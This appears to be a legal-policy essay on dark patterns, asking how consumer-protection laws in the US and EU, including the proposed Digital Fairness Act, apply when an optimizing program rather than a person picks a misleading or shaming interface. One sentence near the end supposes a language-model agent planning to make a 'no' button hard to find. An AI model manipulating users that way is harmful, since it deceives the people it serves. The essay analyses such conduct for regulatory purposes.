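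Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) go further in *Digital Fairness Act*. They argue that manipulative and addictive patterns "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models." They were campaigning for an ambitious law, but if they are even roughly right, few companies could claim that they didn't foresee these patterns.

The proposal would bar a trader from using profiling to set personalized prices in a way reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to process extra data to find out. Suppose a program learns to charge more to people who keep returning to a page for emergency loans. If nobody has labeled those people as vulnerable, the company may escape this rule, though it might still violate the general ban on unfair practices.

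The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable, to include people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment." In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) stresses in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies observe and adapt to these weaknesses. The words "of such gravity" could exclude many people in these situations. The average-consumer test would probably still apply to a program that learns to show a misleading layout to shoppers who are merely tired.

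Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, also criticizes the proposal for leaving users to protect themselves by switching features off. The Commission considered turning addictive features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

Experiments strengthen this criticism. A company that must offer an off switch can test where to put it, and a program rewarded for time spent in the app will favor the place where the fewest people find it. Article 29 of the proposal addresses this problem. As Sibony and colleagues summarize it, the article bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

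The table applies each law to the swapped buttons, assuming that a program chose them and nobody meant to mislead anyone.

| Law | Does it cover the swapped buttons? | What a regulator must prove | Whose perspective counts | Does lack of intent help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Yes, if they ask for consent to use personal information | A substantial effect on choice; reversed buttons are a listed example | Users, with no "average consumer" in the definition | Not once the company knows, and probably not before; it can lower the penalty |
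| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes for a paid membership; uncertain for a free list | Likely deception and a likely change in a decision | The average consumer, or the average member of a vulnerable group | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Rarely, because the Directive or the GDPR usually applies instead | Deception, manipulation or material impairment of choice | The platform's users | No |
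| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Very unlikely | A banned technique, distorted behavior and significant harm | The people whose behavior the system distorts | Perhaps, because of "purposefully" |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Yes for a paid membership; probably for a free list | Likely deception, manipulation or material distortion of economic behavior | Probably the average consumer, as in the Directive | No |
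| DETOUR Act (proposed) | Only on very large services seeking consent or data | A purpose or substantial effect of impairing choice; for the experiment, missing consent | Users | No |

### Do "impair" and "manipulate" give fair warning?

Dickinson objects that words such as "manipulation" and "impairment" are so vague that they could cover truthful but especially persuasive offers that regulators think people would be better off refusing. Dickinson expects companies to respond to this uncertainty by experimenting less with new designs. An effect test makes the problem worse, because a company can't be sure how people will react to a screen until they have seen it.

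People with different views of regulation agree that the concept of a dark pattern is unclear. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (Yi and Li, 2024) reviews 65 studies and concludes that the term's expanding scope and the difficulty of identifying harm that the law can act on hinder effective regulation. The law firm Cozen O'Connor notes in *California Announces Dark Patterns as an Enforcement Priority* that dark patterns can be difficult to identify even with California's regulations. The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026) refer to "potential legal uncertainty" while supporting new rules.

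The usual reply is to list examples. A business that reads California's regulations has clear warning about double negatives, fake countdown clocks and reversed buttons. The Digital Fairness Act would ban ten dark patterns outright, including false low-stock claims, preselected extras and repeated pressure to reverse a decision. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the bans would give companies clear boundaries, and that existing law already prohibited many of these practices but did not stop them, partly because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments.

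Lists are especially useful for automated design because an engineer can turn most of the items into limits on what a program may try. A rule against preselecting a box is easy to code, unlike a rule against impairing autonomy.

Brandstätter (2026), in *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups*, reports that business groups asked the Commission to pause the new law and enforce the existing ones first. That position is somewhat hard to reconcile with a complaint about notice, since the existing Directive is at least as general as the new proposal. It is fairer to criticize the proposed timetable, which would give companies only 12 months after the law enters into force to redesign their interfaces.

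General wording is also less likely to catch a company by surprise if the company has been warned about a particular screen. California's phrase "knows of and does not remedy" describes such a company. A regulator could reserve its largest penalties for companies that had been warned and order the others to change the design. That would answer much of the complaint about unfair surprise, though a company would still have to pay to redesign a screen it had thought lawful.

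The objection still holds for persuasion. A survey can show whether people have a false belief, but no equally direct question can show whether a design impaired their choice. Every successful design changes what some people do, so a change in behavior is not enough to show impairment. Recital 67 protects legitimate advertising practices that comply with EU law, but someone must still decide which practices are legitimate. Giving test users a goal and counting failures works for a privacy setting or a cancellation page, where people usually know what they want. It works less well for an offer they had not considered before seeing it.

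Automated design is a strong reason for legislators to keep the general words alongside the lists. If a program can't preselect a box or reverse the buttons, it will select whatever else raises sign-ups, and some of those designs won't be on any list. The Commission could add items to the European list without new legislation, but it would first have to notice each new trick.

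## Google's framework and the argument that intent should count

Most of the laws described so far leave intent out of the definition of a deceptive design. Google's white paper *Unpacking deceptive design* (2025) proposes a way to assess dark patterns that gives intent some role. It is meant partly as a tool for designers and product teams. A reviewer considers four things: what the user was trying to do, what the company wanted the design to achieve, the mechanism the design used, and its impact on the user.

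Google has an interest in how regulators define dark patterns, because it sells the ads in its search results and tests design details as small as shades of blue. A rule that depended on intent would generally help Google, since few of its experiments begin with someone planning to mislead people. Two of the paper's examples also closely resemble products of its rival Amazon. One is an e-reader that won't open the standard format used by libraries and other booksellers, and the other is a marketplace whose "Buy Box" favors its own delivery service. The paper does list disguised ads as a dark pattern, but its two examples are a news website and a mobile app, not a search engine.

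The paper reports a survey of 12,000 adults in six European countries. Participants saw dark patterns three at a time and picked the most and least acceptable. They objected most to patterns that cost people money, which is a good reason to consider impact. But Google doesn't report asking whether people mind a confusing screen less when it is an accident, and it lists designers' intent as a topic for further research. So the survey doesn't really support the framework's argument that intent should count.

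### The same buttons, graded twice

Suppose a designer swaps the "yes" and "no" buttons to trick people into joining a mailing list, and a bandit algorithm at another company selects the same layout because it gets more sign-ups. Google would call a design a dark pattern when "some" of three conditions hold.

| Condition | A designer swaps the buttons | A program selects the swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|
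| The user's goal conflicts with the design's goal | Yes | Yes |
| The mechanism "deliberately" manipulates or steers the user | Yes | Probably not |
| The user suffers a negative outcome | Yes | Yes |

The paper doesn't specify how many conditions are enough. If two are enough, both versions are dark patterns, but if a company could insist on all three, the accidental version would not count as one.

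Google also suggests rating how unacceptable a design is by how far the two goals conflict, how deceptive the mechanism is in itself, and how serious the consequences are. A high score on one of these can be enough to make a design highly unacceptable. The two versions should get the same score on all three, because none of the ratings depends on what anyone was thinking. Even the design's "goal" means what the company wants from the interaction, such as more sales, and the company running the program wants sign-ups as much as the designer does. So although the framework emphasizes intent, it treats an accidentally deceptive design almost as severely as a deliberately deceptive one.

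The company's goal also does little to separate good designs from bad ones. The paper's example of an honest design is a clear newsletter form meant to get more subscribers, and the swapped buttons are meant to do the same. The buttons differ from the form in their mechanism and impact, which an effect test already covers.

A rule that depended on intent would also have to settle whose intent counts. In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää examined four of the most cited articles on the subject and found that claims about designers' intentions often lacked empirical evidence. The causes of deceptive patterns they collected from the wider literature range from malice and pressure from managers to poor skills and a sincere wish to help users. "Designer" can mean one person, a team, or anyone responsible for the product.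 A junior designer who reluctantly follows a sales target and the manager who set it may have different intentions, and a court would have to choose between them.

### Ambiguous effects and honest mistakes

The law professor Justin Hurwitz makes a more careful case in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (2020). He thinks the FTC should use its existing powers before Congress creates new ones, and he doesn't propose adding intent to Section 5. But where companies compete on design, he would mostly leave them alone unless a pattern is "overtly intentional or exceptionally harmful." His reasons are probably the best available for giving intent more weight.

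Many designs help some people and hurt others. PlayStation displayed its 12-month subscription in larger type than its one-month subscription, which critics treated as a dark pattern. Hurwitz points out that most players may want the cheaper annual rate and like finding it easily. The American radio network NPR urges listeners to give monthly because monthly donors tend to keep giving. Hurwitz jokes that nobody would accuse NPR of a trick, but that the same practice is "clearly deceptive" when Microsoft or Adobe uses it.

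The joke is a good argument against judging designs by motive, since the donor and the software customer face the same choice whatever we think of the organization. If we don't know whether a design helps or hurts people, we should measure its effects, because we can't infer the answer from the designer's good intentions. Deception law already leaves most of these cases alone. A donor who understands that the gift repeats every month, for example, has no false belief. The hard case is a design that helps 85% of people and misleads the other 15%, because the significant minority standard doesn't directly count the people the design helps. Even then, we need to know whether another design would help the 85% without misleading anyone.

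Hurwitz also argues that confusing design is often an ordinary mistake. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which an ambiguous indicator light misled the operators. Perrow argued that sufficiently complex systems will sometimes fail in ways their creators can't prevent. Websites are complex too, and a page built for desktop computers may hide an important option on a phone and look like a trick. People's reactions are also hard to predict. When the British government tried various messages to encourage organ donation, one with a photograph reduced registrations.

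This is a good reason not to assume malice, but the screen still misleads people and someone still has to fix it. In 2017 the Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker, and investigators found that its touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The case for redesigning the system didn't depend on anyone having wanted a collision. The government discovered through a randomized trial that the organ-donation photograph had backfired. Companies that run such trials every day can't easily claim that nobody can know how people will react, at least if they could have measured understanding as well as clicks.

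Hurwitz would rather rely on competition, since customers dislike awkward interfaces and browsers now block most pop-up windows. Competition should work reasonably well against annoyances, but it works less well against the swapped buttons, because someone who doesn't know they joined a list has no reason to look for a better website.

### What each kind of deception law does well

Calling a company deceptive also assigns blame, and it seems wrong to blame people who tried to be honest. Except in cases of clearly intentional fraud, Hurwitz would usually start by having the company stop the practice. He would also let companies defend a design with records from the time showing that they had consumers' interests in mind. This seems fair, but a company whose software picked the screen won't have such records unless somebody checked how the screen affected customers.

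The law can take account of blame without making intent part of the definition of deception. Klass (2012), in *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception*, gives the example of a false statement that leads someone to sign a contract. If the speaker knew the statement was false, or was reckless about it, the other party can sue for deceit and may get punitive damages. They can get compensation if the speaker was careless, and can still get out of the contract if the speaker made an innocent mistake about something important. The statement is equally false in each case, and the speaker's state of mind affects only the consequences. The FTC's remedies roughly follow the same idea, since some of them depend on knowledge.

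Klass divides deception laws by what they look for: a false meaning, a bad purpose, or a tendency to cause false beliefs.

| What the law looks for | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Lies, including those told only once | Layouts that mislead without stating anything false |
| A purpose to mislead or conceal | New tricks that no rule describes | Accidents, and motives nobody can prove |
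| A likely effect on beliefs | Practices repeated in the same form for many people | One-off dealings |

Sometimes only purpose separates a wrong from an accident. In *Schneider v. Heath*, an English case from 1813, a seller kept a ship afloat so that the buyer wouldn't see its rotten hull. Klass argues that the seller would not have concealed anything if he had kept it in the water because the dry dock was full, even though he would have done the same thing and the buyer would have known just as little. A law based on purpose can also cover tricks that nobody has thought to prohibit, which is useful against people who study the rules to evade them.

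A law based on effects requires practices whose effects can be tested. Klass contrasts such practices with *Vokes v. Arthur Murray* (1968), in which a dance studio allegedly used 16 months of flattery to sell a widow 2,302 hours of lessons. No experiment could recreate that relationship, but a pair of buttons that thousands of people see in the same form is close to ideal for an effect test. Researchers can show the buttons to a sample at a small cost per customer.

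Personalization makes the buttons more like the dance studio. If software shows each layout to only a few people, researchers have less to test, which weakens a law based on effects. A law based on purpose would normally help with one-off dealings, but here there is no purpose to find. A law against false statements doesn't help either if the layout contains no false statement. The weakness of all three kinds of law in this situation is probably the best argument for something like Willis's presumption, which starts from what customers believe.

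Klass shares the worry about fair warning, because people wouldn't know how to comply with a rule against anything that measurably causes false beliefs. A company that tests its screens has a weaker objection than most, since it can find out what people believe before it launches a screen, although both testing and being wrong cost money.

Like the FTC, courts use intent as a shortcut in cases under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that businesses use to sue competitors over false advertising. The statute imposes strict liability, so even honest and careful advertisers can be liable. Yet according to Klass, courts don't require a plaintiff to prove that an ad misled people if the advertiser intended it to.

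### Who should pay for an honest mistake?

Hurwitz worries that heavy regulation would discourage useful experiments. Software companies often release an early version to one group of customers and improve it as they go, and a rule requiring a finished design would hurt small companies most. Dickinson similarly warns that uniform restrictions on data tools block good uses along with bad ones.

An invented example helps show when this problem is serious. Suppose a company can spend $5,000 per variant on a comprehension check, in which it asks people what they think they agreed to. The check always catches a misleading variant, and each misleading variant the company releases does $400,000 of harm to customers. Under strict liability, the company pays for that harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which here means skipping a check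 that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average.

| | 2% of variants mislead | 1% of variants mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per unchecked variant | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the check | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict liability | The company checks | The company doesn't check, and pays for the harm |
| Negligence | The company checks | The company doesn't check, and customers bear the harm |

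At 2%, both rules lead to the same behavior. At 1%, which is below the break-even point of 1.25%, the check isn't worth its cost under either rule, so the only immediate difference is who loses the $4,000.

At 1%, the rules also affect how many variants the company tries. Suppose a new variant would bring in $3,000 of honest profit on average. The company would try it under negligence but not under strict liability, where it would have to pay $4,000 for harm. Strict liability gives the better result here, because the experiment would cost customers more than it earns the company. The company would try a variant worth $6,000 under either rule. Negligence looks even worse if some of the customers' losses become company revenue, because the company then profits from mistakes it doesn't have to pay for.

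But suppose the $3,000 variant would also save customers $2,000 worth of time, which the company can't charge them for. The total benefit is now $5,000, more than the harm, but a company facing strict liability still won't try the variant. So Hurwitz is right that liability without fault can discourage useful experiments. It does so mainly when much of the benefit goes to customers, as it might with a simpler form or a clearer menu.

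A practical disadvantage of negligence is that a court has to know whether the rate of misleading variants is closer to 1% or 2%. Even a company's record on 100 earlier variants wouldn't settle this, because a 2% rate would produce no more than one misleading variant about 40% of the time, and a 1% rate would produce at least two about 26% of the time. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know the rate, and the company has to estimate it using its own information, which is the best available.

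The company can also check only the variant it launches. Suppose it tests 20 variants and launches the winner, and that misleading variants always beat honest ones. Even if only 1% of variants mislead, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 does, and therefore that the winner does. If nearly all the harm comes after launch, checking the winner costs $5,000 and prevents about $73,000 of harm on average. Misleading variants won't always win, but the check would still pay for itself if they won only one time in ten. A reasonable company would therefore check its winners under a negligence rule too, so the choice between the rules would matter much less than it first appears.

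The company might reply that it couldn't have foreseen which layout the program would pick. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that courts shouldn't excuse developers just because the exact way the harm came about was novel or obscure. This reasoning applies well to a company that rewards a program for sign-ups and gets a confusing layout.

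### Programs that have no intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the principle that people shouldn't get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. They suggest two ways to achieve this. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. And where the law would require proof of a person's knowledge or purpose, it could instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably.

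Section 5 would hardly change, because it has no intent requirement to replace. But if courts treated foreseeable confusion as intended, the FTC could presume that a false reading is reasonable even when a program picks the words, which it otherwise can't do. Fraud law would change much more, because if a bandit algorithm selected an ad label, a customer might win a fraud case over it by showing that the company had been careless.

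That would be odd, because the company would still escape a fraud claim if a human designer had carelessly made the same label without anyone knowing it was misleading. Ayres and Balkin would justify the difference by the purpose of an intent requirement, which is to protect human liberty and keep people from censoring themselves for fear of crossing a line by accident. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is convincing about the program, but Hurwitz is concerned about the manager who decides whether to run the experiment, and who can be frightened. Still, less is lost when a manager hesitates over the order of two buttons than when a citizen hesitates to criticize a politician.

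*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI system's intention from the aims of its designer, product or user, or from its foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects is close to applying an effect test. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents stuck to goals and developed strategies. These factors could matter for a language-model agent that writes itself a plan to make the "no" button hard to find, but they are much less useful for a bandit algorithm, which only keeps a running average for each layout.

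### Manipulation without a false belief

So far the swapped buttons have always left somebody with a false belief. Suppose instead that a program tests several wordings for the button that declines an offer and selects "No thanks, I don't want to save money," an example of confirmshaming, because more people accept the offer when they see it. Nobody at the company wanted to shame anyone, so it isn't obvious that this counts as manipulation.

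On one influential view, the shaming button probably doesn't count as manipulation, because it is in plain sight and nobody intended to exploit anything. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence, and one of their main examples is advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. A related article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities." *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) quotes a version of Susser and colleagues' definition that also requires the influence to be intentional.

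The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects both requirements. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), he argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless. He later replaced "careless" with "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because manipulators can plan very carefully. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a manipulator wants to influence someone effectively, but revealing reasons to that person is not why they choose their method. A friend who wants you to see a film might describe it well or make you feel guilty. If the friend chooses guilt because it works, without caring whether it gives you a reason to see the film, they are manipulating you.

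This view excludes purely accidental influence. Suppose a company changes its buttons from blue to green to match a new logo, and sign-ups happen to rise. That influence is accidental, but it stops being accidental if a program keeps the green buttons because sign-ups rose, even though nobody intended to manipulate anyone. By this standard, most of what a bandit algorithm does is not accidental, since it selects screens for their effect on people.

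But the program is just as indifferent when it picks a good screen. If a clear explanation of the product gets the most sign-ups, the program selects it for the sign-ups, not because it informs anyone. Klenk's test would then seem to count the clear explanation as manipulative, along with the shaming button. The test describes well what is worrying about the process, but it would be a poor legal rule because it could make almost every experiment scored by sales manipulative.

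*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) offers a compromise. It still requires the influence to be hidden, but counts it as intentional if the manipulator pursues an outcome and neglects the fact that the influence is hidden. That would cover a company that tells a program to maximize sign-ups and never looks at the screens. It wouldn't cover the shaming button or constant nagging, since people can see both.

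### Measuring pressure instead of belief

Laws against manipulation, such as those in California and the European Union, have to deal with designs like these, which a survey of beliefs won't detect. One possible substitute is to ask people again later. In a hypothetical test, a company shows the plain and shaming versions to 1,000 visitors each. A week later, it uses the same neutral screen for both groups to ask everyone who accepted whether they still want the offer.

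| Out of 1,000 visitors | "No thanks" | "No thanks, I don't want to save money" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 120 | 180 |
| Still want it a week later | 108 | 112 |
| Change their minds | 12 | 68 |

For every 1,000 people, the shaming button gets 60 more acceptances than the plain control version, but only four more people still want the offer a week later. The difference of 56 is a fair estimate of how many people accepted under pressure and regretted it. This estimate doesn't depend on anyone's having a false belief or on anyone's intentions.

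The FTC already gives people three days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door salespeople, partly because of high-pressure tactics. Klass classifies this rule as a law based on effects, and a customer can cancel without showing that the salesperson lied or meant any harm. A focus on effects also allows useful pressure. Hurwitz mentions watches that nag people to stand up every hour, but people who keep these reminders on presumably want them.

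The method can miss regret, because some people forget about the offer or are too tired to reconsider. Courts also have no line of cases for deciding whether 5.6% of visitors is too many. The method is least reliable for the most powerful designs, since someone whom a gambling app has drawn into compulsive betting may say every week that they want to continue. So an effect test can work without a false belief, but only if people eventually get far enough away from the pressure to judge it.

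### Disloyal design

For the remaining cases, it may help to ask whose interests a design serves. In *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design*, Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues (2025) argue that most dark patterns are wrong because they involve "wrongful self-dealing", in which a company uses its control of the design to benefit itself at the expense of someone vulnerable to it. They criticize current legal definitions for lacking a clear underlying value and a workable threshold, and for focusing too much on individual choices. The last criticism is a good answer to Hurwitz, who suspects that dark patterns work best when little is at stake and doubts that such small losses justify regulation. Small losses can add up to a large one, since a design that costs five million people $2 each costs them $10 million in total.

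Four of the same researchers had raised the idea a year earlier as a research question in *Design Loyalty Approaches for Dark Patterns* (Gunawan, Choffnes and colleagues, 2024). The paper points to finance and medicine, where professionals already owe duties to the people who depend on them. Breaching such a duty doesn't always require bad intent. For example, a trustee who buys the trust's property for himself can be liable even if he meant well and paid a fair price. Loyalty is therefore a promising standard for automated design, because a program that counts only the company's sign-ups gives no weight to the customer's interests, whatever its engineers intended.

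A duty of loyalty is hard to apply to shops, because customers don't expect a website that sells shoes to put them first, as they would a doctor. Every sale benefits the seller, so the meaning of "wrongful self-dealing" depends mostly on what counts as "wrongful." The duty fits best where people have to trust a company and can't easily check what it does, as with a health app or a service that holds years of their messages, and it fits a one-time purchase much less well.

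*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) suggests using such a duty to create presumptions that a company could rebut, and experiments could supply the evidence. If a variant increased both sign-ups and the share of people who changed their minds, a court could presume that the company had gained at its users' expense and require it to explain. The shaming button would trigger that presumption, but a clear explanation of the product normally wouldn't. The company could rebut it by showing that people changed their minds for some other reason, such as a competitor's sale that week, but not just by showing that nobody had meant to pressure them.
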